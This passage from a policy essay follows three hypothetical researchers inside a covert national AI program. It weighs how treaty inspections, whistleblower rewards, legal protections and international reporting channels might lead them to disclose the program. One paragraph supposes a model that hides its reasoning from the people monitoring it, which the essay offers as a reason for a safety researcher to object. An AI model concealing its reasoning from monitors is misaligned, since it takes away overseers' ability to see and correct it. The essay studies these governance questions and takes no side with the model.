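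Ruth can also learn something without intelligence about the rival, by asking whether her government has complained. Under the draft agreement, a state that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days and request an inspection of the suspected site. A government with real evidence would have a good reason to do both. If it has done neither, Ruth should think it more likely that the accusation is false, though the government may be protecting a spy or trying to avoid inspections in return. Officials could reply that a request would be useless, because the agreement's executive council must approve inspections by consensus and the rival could block one if it had a seat. Article X of a similar draft treaty, from *If Anyone Builds It*, requires only a majority, which would make this excuse harder to use.

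Felix is there for the technical problem. He would keep working if the inspectors found nothing, because the rival was never his reason for working there. He might leave if the problem became dull, which could happen once AI systems took over the interesting research, or if he could do equally interesting work elsewhere. An agreement could make the covert project more attractive to him by closing the legal ones. Governments faced a similar problem after the Cold War, and in 1994 they set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers employed in peaceful work. An equivalent for AI researchers might draw Felix away, though it would not give him a reason to disclose anything.

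Money or the threat of punishment might persuade Felix to speak up. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft agreement warns that people may see such rewards as paying citizens to turn against their own countries. Leaders could also declare in advance that taking part in forbidden research is a serious offense, even under orders. Felix's government would be unlikely to prosecute him while the program lasted, but he might worry that the next government would.

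Nora fears loss of control. She believes the rival is cheating, and thinks the model will be safer if she works on it. Proof that the rival had stopped would remove her reason for staying, as it would Ruth's. But Nora could also change her mind while the rival was still racing. Suppose she finds that the model hides its reasoning from the people monitoring it. If any model built with current methods would do the same, the rival has the same problem, and by her own argument she should stay. If the model does this because her managers cut safety testing from six weeks to one, her project has lost some of the advantage that justified it. She should then object, and consider disclosure if they overrule her. She may be able to discover this cause without inspectors, because it lies within her own project.

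### Who could tell them, and whom could they tell?

Rival governments have verified facts about each other before. Under a 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched every truck that left, according to AMC Insights (2026). Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. AI inspectors would probably need new equipment to learn as much. One scheme in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) would use purpose-built devices in data centers, plus a separate data center that both sides have verified.

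However, inspectors report to governments. Ruth's superiors could hide a clean report from her or misrepresent it, as Alibek's did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that employees regularly visit a building that the inspectors control, where employees could privately check their employer's declarations against what they know. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. These visits are meant to collect information from employees, but if both governments agreed in advance, inspectors could also use them to tell people like Ruth what they had found in the rival country.

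A covert program would leave its staff off the visiting list. Inspectors could look for missing names by comparing the list with published research, and those who did visit could mention absent colleagues. But if the program had vetted its staff well and kept them apart from everyone else, they might all lie.

The strongest U.S. proposal for protecting AI whistleblowers is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would cover people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. California's SB 53 protects safety reports only if the risk involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also narrowed the group of people it protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

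The federal bill has gaps too. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, find that it leaves out people who test a company's models for an outside organization. It also does not protect an employee's visa or cover disclosures to the public. Even without these gaps, it would help Nora more at a company than in a secret government program. She could report to the attorney general, a regulator or a member of Congress, but the attorney general and the regulator might answer to the president who had ordered the violation. A member of Congress might be better, especially one who had not been told about the program.

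*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. This would make it harder for a company to hide a dangerous model from the government, but the government could hide one from the rest of the world as easily as before.

For that reason, insiders may need a channel outside their own country. The draft agreement would let them report to an international body, anonymously if they wished, and would cancel any contract forbidding this. Member states would offer them and their families asylum. A government already breaking the agreement could hardly be trusted to honor these promises, so Nora would have to rely on another country to protect her. She would also have to think about what that country might do with her report. The draft agreement allows member states, as a last resort, to sabotage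 or bomb a site developing superintelligence. Nora might want the program to end but still hesitate to reveal its location, because her colleagues work there.
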